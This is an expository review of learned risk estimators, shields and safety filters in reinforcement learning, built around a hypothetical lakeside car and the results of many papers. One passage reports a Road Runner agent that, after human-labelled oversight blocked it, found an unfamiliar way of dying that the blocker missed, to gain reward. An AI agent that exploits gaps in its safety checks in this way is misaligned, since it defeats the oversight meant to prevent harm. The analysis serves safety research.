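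Searching through more plans also makes the system more likely to find a dangerous one that the risk head misses, even if the miss rate is small. In the mazes, the risk head of Deng and colleagues missed about 4 per cent of dangerous plans. If all 384 candidates were dangerous, about 15 would still pass, and the system would choose one of them.

Dangers that are absent from the training data are harder still. Disagreement among networks can be a warning, but networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* acknowledges that even a perfectly solved filter would offer assurance only with respect to the data used to train its world model and classifier. Suppose the lakeside car's training data shows the lake only as open water. In winter, snow on thin ice makes the lake look like a field, and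 the world model may predict that the car can drive across it. All 512 simulated futures would then look safe, and simulating more wouldn't help.

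## How do missed dangers and false alarms affect accidents and learning?

Suppose the lakeside car trains for a million steps, about 28 hours of driving, and 0.5 per cent of the actions it proposes are dangerous. Its risk estimator has a miss rate of 2 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which would be respectable for an image classifier. The gate then sorts the actions as follows:

| | Dangerous actions | Safe actions |
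|---|---|---|
| Gate blocks | 4,900 | 49,750 |
| Gate lets through | 100 | 945,250 |

If every missed dangerous action puts the car in the lake, this happens 100 times, or about once every 17 minutes. The gate also blocks a safe action about every two seconds. Only 9 per cent of its blocks (4,900 out of 54,650) stop a dangerous action, because safe actions are so common that the 5 per cent blocked by mistake far outnumber all the dangerous ones.

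### How low the miss rate has to be

If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of getting through the million steps without an accident is

(1 − m)⁵⁰⁰⁰

where m is the miss rate. At 2 per cent this is practically zero. To make it 95 per cent, the miss rate has to be about 0.001 per cent, or one miss in roughly 97,000 dangerous actions.

Demonstrating such a rate is harder still. If a network catches all of n dangerous test examples, the designer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a rate of 0.001 per cent takes about 290,000 dangerous examples without a miss. At the rates Saunders and colleagues recorded in Pong, a person would need about 15 months of continuous labelling to collect them. A single miss would raise the number needed to about 460,000. Catching all of the 120 Pong catastrophes would show only that the miss rate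 is below about 2.5 per cent, which would still allow more than 120 plunges into the lake.

The number of accidents depends on the number of dangerous proposals as much as on the miss rate. If the car learned to propose only 50 dangerous actions in a million steps, a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would be enough, and about 2,900 test examples could establish that rate. This is a strong reason to train the policy to avoid danger even when a gate is in place. The false alarms would remain, though, and only about one block in a thousand would then be justified.

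### When mistakes come in clusters

Real misses are correlated, since a network that misjudges a bend at dusk will probably misjudge it again the next evening. Suppose the dangerous actions are spread evenly over 50 bends, and the network catches all of them at 49 bends and none at the other. Its miss rate is still 2 per cent. If each training run uses ten bends chosen at random, 80 per cent of runs have no accidents and the other 20 per cent have about 500 each. The average is still 100 accidents per run, but a designer who watched two or three runs without accidents could easily conclude that the car was safe.

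Clustering also makes test data less informative. A test with 290,000 images from ten of the bends would have the same 80 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. For a claim about new bends, the number of different bends in the test matters more than the number of images.

In practice, test sets are much smaller. Shithil and Liu set the thresholds for each of their tasks with 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Even if a gate caught all 50 failures, this would show only that it misses fewer than about 6 per cent of failures. They also moved both thresholds up and down by 20 per cent, and the final success rate changed by less than 9 per cent in every task. This is reassuring about task performance, but success rates don't measure how many more accidents a looser threshold allows.

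*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) uses a statistical test to choose its thresholds. For the last quarter of training, its risk classifiers stop learning and the agent stops exploring. Each mission type then gets the largest threshold that keeps a 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate within a set limit. If no threshold qualifies, the system certifies only the plan to stand down. With a limit of 5 per cent, a mission type would need at least 59 flights without a violation to pass. According to the paper, passing doesn't certify the final policy, because the policy keeps changing during those flights and the designers use the same flights to choose the threshold. The paper therefore tests the trained policy separately.

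### Error rates with different denominators

Published error rates are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports a false-safe rate, which is the share of states predicted safe that led to a violation. The best method kept this rate below 1.2 per cent on all 15 simulated systems, while another method's rate was above 50 per cent on a landing rocket. For the lakeside car, the false-safe rate is 100 out of 945,350, or 0.01 per cent, although the gate misses 2 per cent of the dangerous actions. A gate that never blocked anything would have a false-safe rate of only 0.5 per cent.

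The choice of test actions can also inflate the miss rate. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) checks its estimator on the actions the agent carried out, and finds that it had rated a non-negligible share of the unsafe ones as safe, errors the paper calls false positives. For the lakeside gate, this method would give a miss rate of 100 per cent, because the gate stops every dangerous action it recognises and so all 100 that the car carries out are misses. To measure the rate properly, designers also have to record the blocked proposals and find out, perhaps in a simulator, what they would have led to. The paper could not calculate a miss rate for two of its tasks because the agent had no violations in them.

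### What moving the threshold buys

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms. How steep the trade is depends on how well the scores separate dangerous actions from safe ones. Suppose the logits of each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two curves lie 3.7 standard deviations apart, which fits the error rates of the lakeside gate. Moving the threshold then gives these results over a million steps:

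| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accidents | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 425 | 9,950 |
| 5% | 2% | 100 | 49,750 |
| 20% | 0.2% | 11 | 199,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.5 | 497,500 |
| 71% | 0.001% | 0.05 | about 709,000 |

The car has a 95 per cent chance of an accident-free run only if the gate overrides seven in ten safe actions. An estimator that better separates safe actions from dangerous ones would help far more than a better threshold.

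With well-calibrated scores, there is a simple rule for where to set the threshold. Blocking pays when the expected cost of the accident is greater than the expected cost of a needless block, which happens when the risk exceeds

c ÷ (c + L)

where c is the cost of blocking a safe action and L the cost of an accident. If needless braking costs 0.5 points and losing the car costs 5,000, the threshold should be about 0.0001. A network trained on 120 accidents can't reliably tell a risk of 0.0001 from a risk of 0.001, so in practice designers choose a threshold by trying several.

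*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a trade-off between safety and exploration for an agent that balances a pole on a cart. With high thresholds, the agent covered more of the environment, but its safety during exploration was catastrophically poor.

### Kiemel and colleagues' threshold sweep

Kiemel and colleagues measured the same trade-off on their simulated robot arm by varying the threshold and recording how many actions the recovery policy replaced. The policy replaced no actions at a threshold of 1 and all of them at 0.

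For the reaching task, thresholds were chosen to replace a preset share of actions at the start of training. The table compares two risk networks, one that scores the state and action jointly and one that scores the predicted next state.

| Moving obstacles | Actions replaced at start | Targets per second: state and action | Targets per second: next state | Time to collision: state and action | Time to collision: next state |
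|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station and asteroid | 14.0% | 1.01 | 0.94 | 423 s | 887 s |
| Space station and asteroid | 16.5% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 428 s | 1,647 s |
| Thrown balls | 15.0% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 69 s | 69 s |
| Thrown balls | 30.0% | 0.52 | 0.51 | 89 s | 83 s |
| A person moving their hands | 6.5% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 96 s | 114 s |
| A person moving their hands | 7.5% | 0.49 | 0.63 | 191 s | 139 s |

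A stricter threshold always reduced the number of targets reached, but the gain in safety varied widely. With thrown balls, replacing twice as many actions reduced the targets reached by about a quarter and delayed collisions by only 14 to 20 seconds. The arm was then about as safe as under the recovery policy alone, which lasted 85 seconds, so an even lower threshold could hardly have helped. Near the person, replacing one more percentage point of actions doubled the first network's time to a collision but reduced the targets reached by 38 per cent. Among the orbiting obstacles, the stricter setting left the first network's time to a collision almost unchanged and nearly doubled the second's. Each setting produced a different trained policy, so some of these differences may come from the policies and not from the thresholds.

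The share of replaced actions also changed during training. With the first network and the looser settings, it fell from 14.0 to 9.1 per cent among the orbiting obstacles but rose from 6.5 to 10.0 per cent near the person, where the task kept bringing the arm into danger. A threshold chosen for an untrained agent may therefore lead to quite a different number of interventions once the agent is trained.

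A more accurate risk check can improve safety without many more interventions. Kiemel and colleagues also replaced the risk network with a direct simulation of the recovery policy, and varied how far ahead it looked while the arm moved at random among the orbiting obstacles:

| Steps simulated after the action | Actions replaced | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 2.7 s |
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.8 s |
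| 5 | 7.5% | 170 s |
| 20 | 7.5% | over 2,000 s |

Extending the simulation from 5 steps to 20 made the arm at least ten times safer with no increase in replaced actions. With braking as the fallback, the share of replaced actions was higher (9.7 per cent) and the arm was far less safe. But a longer simulation is not always more accurate. With thrown balls, extending it from 20 steps to 30 raised the share of replaced actions from 7.1 to 8.4 per cent and cut the time to a collision from 160 to 116 seconds. A single simulation relies on guesses about where the next balls will come from, and a longer one contains more guesses.

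### How false alarms get in the way of learning

A false alarm blocks an action and also prevents the agent from learning what would have happened. If the gate always stops the car from accelerating on a bridge, the training data will never include the safe crossings that would correct the estimator. A network gives the same image the same score each time, so the error repeats. If false alarms were independent and occurred at 5 per cent of steps, the car would cross a ten-step bridge unhindered about 60 per cent of the time. If the same false alarm occurs on every attempt, the car never gets across, and it cannot complete the task when the bridge is the only way to its destination.

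*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shields that learn a model of the environment with an "oracle" shield that has the exact model. Both kinds of shield had about the same number of violations in most environments. But with two versions of the learned shield, the agent found the goal by following a few narrow paths, and the paper concludes that agents need to explore beyond the states the shield allows.

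The air-mission system does this on a budget. It lets the agent try plans that the risk model rejects as long as

violations < 0.05 × (missions flown + 1)

for that type of mission. One violation closes exploration for about 20 missions. The rule gives the estimator a chance to correct its false alarms and holds the violation rate near 5 per cent, however slowly the estimator learns. It is no use for the lakeside car, which can't afford one violation in 20 drives.

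Caution can prevent success even when the alarm is justified. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), an agent whose movements are uncertain has to reach a goal without running out of fuel. The shield sends it back to refuel whenever it might stray too far from a station. In very short episodes, the shielded agent never reached the goal, while an unshielded agent that took the risk often got there in under 13 steps. The disadvantage faded in longer episodes because the shielded agent had time for several attempts.

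Blocking risky actions can also destabilise training. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (2023) varied how strongly a shield suppressed such actions while a robot guide dog learned to navigate. Full suppression made learning diverge, probably because the robot explored too little. When the shield was switched on only after training, 92 per cent of episodes were free of collisions, compared with 32 per cent without it. This approach suits training in a simulator, where collisions do no harm. With noisy sensors, mild suppression during training worked better, because the robot could adapt to the shield.

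*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) found a similar problem when a safe controller took over abruptly and often. The network that estimates the agent's values made larger and larger errors until training began to diverge. The paper attributes this to sudden jumps in the data between the learner's actions and the controller's. Justified takeovers cause such jumps too, but at the lakeside gate's error rates, more than nine in ten takeovers would be false alarms.

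### Experiments that change the estimator's accuracy

Few experiments make an estimator worse on purpose and then count both accidents and reward. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) come closest in *TraCeS*. Their estimator learns from labels that record only whether a run, or the first part of one, stayed within a safety limit. It divides the blame among the individual steps, and the agent learns to keep the total low. There is no gate. They gave the estimator 1,000 labelled runs and flipped some of the labels at random, so that safe runs counted as violations and vice versa. The table shows average costs and rewards for four simulated robots:

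| Robot task | Measure | No labels wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Cost | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Ant | Reward | 2,522 | 2,607 | 2,293 | 2,346 |
| Hopper | Cost | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
| Hopper | Reward | 1,426 | 1,344 | 1,373 | 1,310 |
| AntRun | Cost | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| AntRun | Reward | 494 | 469 | 364 | 310 |
| CarRun | Cost | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |
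| CarRun | Reward | 566 | 544 | 532 | 457 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the method copes well with up to 10 per cent of labels wrong, and that it tends to become more cautious as the noise increases. The AntRun results fit this description: with 20 per cent of labels wrong, reward fell by 37 per cent while cost hardly changed. In Hopper, however, noise made the agents less safe. Their average cost nearly doubled with only 5 per cent of labels wrong, and at 20 per cent it was 2.7 times as high, with 8 per cent less reward. The standard deviation of the cost also rose from 4.7 to 55.2, so some agents must have been far less safe than the average.

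Wrong labels test a system less severely than a wrong estimator does, because random errors partly cancel. If a share e of the labels is flipped at random, a network with plenty of data learns the score e + (1 − 2e)p instead of the true probability p. With e = 0.05, a safe action scores 0.05 and a certain accident scores 0.95, so the scores stay in the same order and a designer can adjust the threshold. Errors that always affect the same bend would not cancel.

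*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) adds noise directly to the critic used to choose between a trained policy and a fallback. The agent reached its goal in all 100 trials at each noise level in each environment. More noise mostly meant more use of the fallback, and performance dropped markedly only when the noise was 200 times the critic's threshold. This critic measures progress rather than danger, and the fallback could presumably reach the goal by itself. Needless interventions hurt performance much more when the fallback can only brake than when it can finish the task.

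*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests the effect of false alarms alone on an agent built on a language model, Claude Sonnet, in five gridworlds. It raised the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless steps that triggered a warning, as high as 50 per cent. The agent's reward did not change in the whisky gridworld, where one obvious action causes the trouble. In another, where the danger was pushing a box where it couldn't be retrieved, the reward fell from 43 to 35 once the rate reached 10 per cent. In a boat race, the agent did worst at 5 per cent and better at higher rates, which may be chance, since it had only three rounds of three episodes. This agent compares episodes and can reason that a warning was a mistake, so an ordinary deep Q-network might cope less well.

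Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, compared two fall predictors for a simulated four-legged robot. On flat ground with random pushes, both had an accuracy of about 62 per cent, but they made different mistakes:

| Robot pushed at random | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Warning before a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
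| New predictor, flat ground | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps |
| Older predictor, flat ground | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps |
| New predictor, rough ground | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps |
| Older predictor, rough ground | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps |

When Ju and colleagues used each predictor to correct robots' actions during training, the new one led to fewer falls when the robots were pushed and did about as well when the disturbance was noise in their own movements. Fewer misses and earlier warnings seem to have outweighed the extra false alarms. (The figures don't quite fit together, because miss and false-alarm rates this low would normally give an accuracy above 80 per cent.) Predicting 25 steps, or half a second, ahead gave the best results. At 50 steps, the predictor intervened too often, which lowered the return and sometimes the success rate.

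Results also depend on when the estimator becomes accurate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), an agent with a pretrained safety critic had almost no violations on a large map. An agent whose critic learned during the task still had 83 to 87 per cent fewer violations than two methods without a shield. In the block task of Thananjeyan and colleagues, results became significantly worse when pretraining used fewer than 1,000 recorded steps.

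### Two theorems about learned fear

Lipton and colleagues proved two results about agents that lose reward in proportion to a learned danger score. The first assumes a perfect danger model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy for the original task is in the danger zone at most a share ε of the time. Then training with a fear factor of λ costs at most

λ × ε

in average reward per step. The proof is short. The best policy would pay at most λε in penalties, so some policy achieves at least its original reward minus λε even with the penalties. The policy that is best under the penalties does at least as well, and taking the penalties away can only raise its reward.

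In the Atari games λ was 0.5, so if the best policy spends 2 per cent of its time in danger, the bound is 0.01, where the largest possible reward is 1. In the hill-climbing game λ was 40, and the same 2 per cent gives a bound of 0.8. Above 2.5 per cent the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The best policy could well spend that much time in danger on a lakeside road, or on the hill, where the reward is highest just below the edge. The agents still learned to stay on the hill, so the theorem doesn't explain their success.

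The theorem limits lost reward but not accidents. The same argument implies that the fearful policy enters the danger zone no more often than the original best policy, but only if the danger model is perfect and the policy is fully trained. It doesn't cover accidents during training.

The second theorem allows for an imperfect danger model. If the agent uses the same discount factor for training and evaluation, the lost return is at most of the order of

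λ × (V + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N

with probability 1 − δ. N is the number of training examples, and V is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of classifier can fit. More examples reduce the loss, and a more flexible network needs more of them.

The proof relies on a bound on the classifier's error rate, which includes a constant of 3,200:

error rate ≤ 3,200 × (V + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N

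For a large network, V is typically at least about as large as the number of weights. With the Pong network's 19,451 weights and roughly 20,000 labelled observations, the formula gives an upper bound of 3,100 on the error rate, which can never exceed 1 anyway. The bound would fall to 1 at about 62 million examples and to 1 per cent at about 6.2 billion. Even a straight line separating points on a plane, with V = 3, would need 1.9 million examples for the same 1 per cent guarantee. The Pong network performed far better than the bound guarantees, as networks generally do, so the theorem is useful for showing which way the error moves but not for calculating how much data to collect.

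The 1/N rate at which the error shrinks is also optimistic, because it normally requires that some network of the chosen type could classify every example correctly. The hindsight labels used for intrinsic fear can contradict one another. When they do, the usual bound on the excess error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

A danger model can also have a low error rate and still be useless, for example if it classifies every state as safe. If 0.5 per cent of states are dangerous and λ = 0.5, such a model misses every danger, but its errors contribute at most about 0.0025 to the lost reward per step.

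Under the theorem, the agent can also plan with a smaller discount factor, which limits how far errors in the danger model spread. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.95 cuts the classifier's part of the bound to a fifth but adds 0.8 to the total, when the reward per step is at most 1.

The main proof takes the danger model's training examples from the states that the current policy visits. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues drop this assumption, because each update of the danger model changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. The bound then gains a further term:

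λ ÷ (1 − γ) × (total change in how often the agent visits each state)

If one update moves 5 per cent of the car's time from some stretches of road to others, the total change is 0.1, counting both losses and gains. With λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the extra term is then 1, equal to the largest possible reward. (The printed formula seems to lack a factor of 1 − γ, which would reduce the term to 0.05.) Collecting more examples from the old policy does not shrink this term.

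## Why can an estimator that tests well fail once the agent is learning?

The images the risk estimator receives change systematically as the policy changes. A gate blocks the dangerous actions that the estimator detects, so the only dangerous actions the agent can learn to repeat are those the estimator misses.

Suppose that of every 1,000 dangerous actions the lakeside car proposes, 999 happen at ordinary bends, where the estimator misses 0.1 per cent. The other happens at a boat ramp, which the network always misclassifies as a side road, so the overall miss rate is 0.2 per cent. The car loses reward for each blocked action, so it learns to propose dangerous actions at bends a thousand times less often. If it still heads for the ramp as often as before, about half of its dangerous proposals now happen there, and the miss rate rises to about 50 per cent even though the network has not changed.

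A held-out test would probably not have revealed the problem. Designers usually set aside part of their recordings for the test, so it has the same mix of places as the training data. In a test with 1,000 dangerous images, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them shows the ramp. If one does and the estimator misses the danger, that single error looks like bad luck.

Normally the car would learn to avoid the ramp too, because it stops collecting reward once it drives into the lake. But suppose the software put the car back on a fast straight after each plunge, where it collected more reward than on the bends. The car would then gain by driving into the lake, and the ramp would be the only way in that the gate didn't block.

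### The Road Runner network that stopped working

The first Road Runner network of Saunders and colleagues failed while the agent was learning. They counted losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe, but an agent that died at the right moment could repeat part of that level, where it scored more than on the harder second level. The network blocked the usual way of doing this, and for a long time deaths were rare. The death rate spiked briefly a few times, but the agent's reward fell during these spikes, so it had a reason to stop. After 16 million frames, the agent found a way of dying that looked unlike anything in the network's training data. Dying this way increased its reward, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent whose actions were never blocked.

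The agent tried actions at random and repeated those that earned points. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong, although the agent did not aim to fool the network. The network had trained on 20,000 frames, about 0.1 per cent of what the agent had seen by the time of the failure.

They then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the network. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Twenty minutes allowed only 0.06 seconds per frame, too little to check them all, so they reviewed episodes and looked for frames where the network disagreed with the human label. Any designer could copy this quick check.

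Wrong labels therefore seem to have caused much of the trouble. But correcting labels doesn't add new situations to the training data, and the retrained network still failed to prevent some deaths. An even earlier version had failed on different images, so the agent had already exposed more than one weakness.

### Fresh labels

Saunders and colleagues suggest several phases of human oversight, so that people can label more data when the agent's behaviour changes. Each phase assumes that the agent will keep behaving much as it did while the person was watching, but a learning agent breaks this assumption with its next update. Labelling also gets slower as the agent gets safer, as the Pong estimate of 110 days showed. Someone must also notice when a new phase is needed. In Road Runner the warning was a rise in deaths, which would come too late if even one death were catastrophic.

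They also propose blocking any action that seems to lead somewhere unfamiliar and letting a person judge it later, so that nobody has to watch all the time. A warehouse robot could stand still until the person answered, but the lakeside car could wait only if it stopped before reaching the unfamiliar stretch. Both would need a reliable test of what is unfamiliar.

### Recognising unfamiliar images

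Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder to detect unfamiliar scenes. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It learns to rebuild the kinds of image it was trained on, so a poor reconstruction suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. When that happened, the robot stopped using its learned navigation network and switched to a simple, safe behaviour. In familiar surroundings, it drove 50 per cent faster than the safe behaviour alone allowed. In new surroundings, it could safely collect training images and extend its range of familiar places.

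They preferred this to measuring disagreement among networks, as Kahn and colleagues did, because such measures may be inaccurate for images very different from the training data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) describes a way to detect unfamiliar behaviour rather than unfamiliar scenery. In simulation, its agent kept a more careful distance from pedestrians who moved in ways it had not seen before, and was safer than an agent that did not account for uncertainty.

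Novelty detection relies on the estimator being right about familiar images. But some of the Road Runner training frames had wrong labels, so the estimator can be wrong about them too. Learning makes this problem worse because the agent's new images join the training set and stop looking new, whether or not their labels are correct. The agent may also try a new action in a familiar place, which novelty detection can't catch from the camera image.

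### Unfamiliar predictions in a world model

A world model can make unfamiliar situations hard to detect by predicting familiar ones instead. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example from a simple driving simulation. The training data contained no drives into a forbidden region. When the world model simulated one, the car jumped out of the region to a safe spot. A safety filter trained on such predictions would classify the region as safe, and an autoencoder would not flag the predicted image as unusual.

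Their filter, UNISafe, therefore measures uncertainty about the step from one latent state to the next. Several networks each predict the next latent state as a spread of possible outcomes, and the uncertainty is

u = spread of all the predictions pooled − average spread of each prediction

A form of entropy measures the spread. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the predictions match and the range reflects randomness in the outcome. If each network predicts a different narrow range, u is large, because the networks have had too little data to learn the outcome.

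The filter then treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. It replaces the safety margin ℓ(z) described earlier with

min{ℓ(z), κ × (ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ a scaling factor. With κ = 1, a state with a comfortable margin of 0.6 gets −0.2 if its uncertainty is 0.2 above the limit. Since the filter looks ahead, it steers the robot away from such states before it reaches them.

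In one driving test, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe drives, so the filter had to infer the danger from the lack of data:

| How the filter recognises the unfamiliar | Unsafe states rated safe | Safe states rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated limit | 5% | 7% |
| Disagreement, limit raised by 0.3 | 57% | 2% |
| Disagreement, limit lowered by 0.3 | 4% | 15% |
| How common the state and action are together | 13% | 2% |
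| How common the state is | 44% | 1% |

Looking at the state alone missed almost half of the danger. The table also shows how much depends on the limit.

The harder test used camera images. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter guarded the same policy from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions filtered |
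|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures without reducing successes, which is a good result for a filter that works from images, but one run in five still failed. The policy had also stopped learning, and the filter had trained on 3,000 recordings of that policy's own runs. The experiment shows that the filter handles gaps in its data better, but not what would happen if an agent spent 16 million frames searching for the remaining gaps.

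Seo and colleagues also tried UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded runs as training data. The test movements were again fixed in advance. The team replayed 50 sequences that had toppled the tower, and fewer toppled it with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

The method assumes that the networks' predictions differ wherever they are wrong, but the networks can all make the same mistake. A fixed policy encounters these shared mistakes only by chance, but a learning agent repeats actions that are not blocked and earn reward, so it may encounter them more and more often. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can be inaccurate even for familiar steps, and say they assume no unexpected disturbances or visual distractions.

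More recent filters also check predictions against what happens. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the world model's predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next camera image. It uses these errors to estimate a range of plausible states for the robot, and bases its decision on the least safe of them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead trains its filter against deliberately disturbed predictions, and uses 200 held-out runs to set the size of the disturbances. In its simulated block-pouring task, an ordinary filter predicted too favourable an outcome and intervened too late.

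None of this helps if the encoder discards the information that distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can then share one latent state, so the filter must treat them alike. For example, if the encoder doesn't capture the faint shine that distinguishes ice from wet asphalt, the filter must either stop the car on every wet road or let it drive onto the ice. Training the encoder on safety labels can help, but only with dangers that somebody has labelled.

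### Critics that overestimate risk

The deliberately cautious critic of *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* gets its overestimates from an extra term in the training loss:

α × (average score of recorded actions − average score of actions the policy would choose now)

Training reduces this term by raising the scores of the actions the policy currently chooses and lowering those of recorded actions. The two effects roughly cancel for an action the policy often takes, but the score rises for one it has only just begun to favour. This addresses the Road Runner problem because the extra caution shifts as the policy changes.

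The agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy to find one that scores below a threshold, which it recalculates after every round of training:

threshold = (1 − γ) × (χ − recent failure rate)

Here χ is the highest acceptable failure rate. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the failure rate reaches 0.03, the threshold falls to zero, and the agent will usually have to take the action with the lowest score.

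The method also limits how far the policy can change in one update, and the paper proves a bound on the new policy's probability of failure:

χ + ζ − Δ ÷ (1 − γ) + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, Δ is how much the critic overestimates the added risk of an action, and δ is the largest change allowed in the policy. ε is the largest effect that the new policy's choice of action has on the risk in any one state. The last term is the price of changing the policy, and it can be enormous. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, it is 14, and a probability can't exceed 1. The critic would have to overestimate by 0.14 on average to cancel it. The bound is useful for showing that smaller updates are safer, but designers should not read it as a promise about a particular robot.

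In simulated navigation, block-pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced the failure rate by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, and earned similar or higher rewards. It also reached a failure rate near zero sooner than a critic that relied on disagreement among networks. But quite a few failures occurred even with χ set to zero, because the critic had little training at first. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

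The extra term raises scores only in states the agent has already recorded. It relies on these resembling the states the agent will visit next, so the updates have to be small. Many small updates can still add up to a large change in the agent's behavior, and the network may give any score at all to a state that hasn't been recorded.

Overestimating risk worked poorly in Seo and colleagues' block-pulling task. They trained two filters with similar losses but no measure of uncertainty, and these had failure rates of 33 and 41 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the ordinary filter. The 41 per cent rate came from a filter that intervened on more than half of the actions. However, both filters learned from a fixed set of recordings, while the conservative critic gets new data, including its own failures, throughout training.

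### Confidence bounds from counting

Another approach is to calculate how uncertain each risk estimate is. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, first published as a preprint in 2023, do this by counting. For every state and action, their agent records how often each next state followed. From the counts it calculates the expected risk over the next few steps, assuming it acts as safely as it can afterwards, and the variance of that estimate. It then computes a cautious risk:

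cautious risk = expected risk + √(variance × C ÷ (1 − C))

C is the confidence required. If the expected risk is 0.05 with a variance of 0.0016, the cautious risk is 0.17 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.09 at 50 per cent. The agent considers only actions whose cautious risk is below a limit and lowers C as it revisits a state. If no action qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk.

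The counts for one square don't change when the agent spends more time on another. In this respect, changes in the agent's behaviour affect the method less than they affect a neural network, which uses the same weights everywhere.

Mitta and colleagues tested it on a 20-by-20 grid, where the agent had to cross a slippery bridge and each move had a 4 per cent chance of going astray. The agent could see which squares within two steps were unsafe. These are averages over ten runs with five possible moves:

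| Knowledge at the start | Risk limit | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 500 | 404 | 54 |
| None | 1% | 1,500 | 506 | 418 |
| Weak | 1% | 500 | 385 | 0.5 |
| Strong | 1% | 500 | 407 | 14 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | – | 1,500 | 415 | 991 |

The agent that started with no knowledge failed more often under the stricter risk limit of 1 per cent, in 28 per cent of episodes compared with 11 per cent under the looser limit. With no data, the agent estimated that every action near danger exceeded the stricter limit, so it picked one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked the safest, and the agent chose it every time. In one square, it kept choosing to stay put until it happened to slip away.

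Mitta and colleagues prove that the risk estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every reachable state and action infinitely often. A safety gate breaks this assumption by blocking actions that seem too risky. The method also relies on counting repeated visits to the same states. It worked in a small version of Pac-Man with about 4,000 states, where the agent failed 68 to 77 times before it had won three quarters of its games. A camera almost never produces the same image twice, so most counts on the lakeside road would stay at zero or one.

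### Calibrating the threshold

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee, however poor the network is. Suppose the designers have 99 dangerous actions that the network did not train on. They sort them by risk score and set the threshold at the tenth lowest. A new dangerous action is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible positions in this ranking, so the chance that it scores above the threshold is 90 per cent. (This assumes there are no ties.)

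The argument works only if the new action is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. A learning agent breaks this assumption as soon as it responds to the gate. If it stops proposing dangerous actions that score high, the dangerous actions it still proposes will score low, and far more than 10 per cent of them may pass. UNISafe's limit on uncertainty has the same restriction. Seo and colleagues calibrated it on runs like those in the training data, so it guarantees only that familiar runs will rarely set off the alarm.

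Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, measured how severe this failure can be in a simulation where a car plans a path past a pedestrian who moves away as the car approaches. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays out of a zone around the prediction, which should be large enough to contain the pedestrian in 90 per cent of runs. But changing the zone's radius also changes the car's path, which changes how the pedestrian moves.

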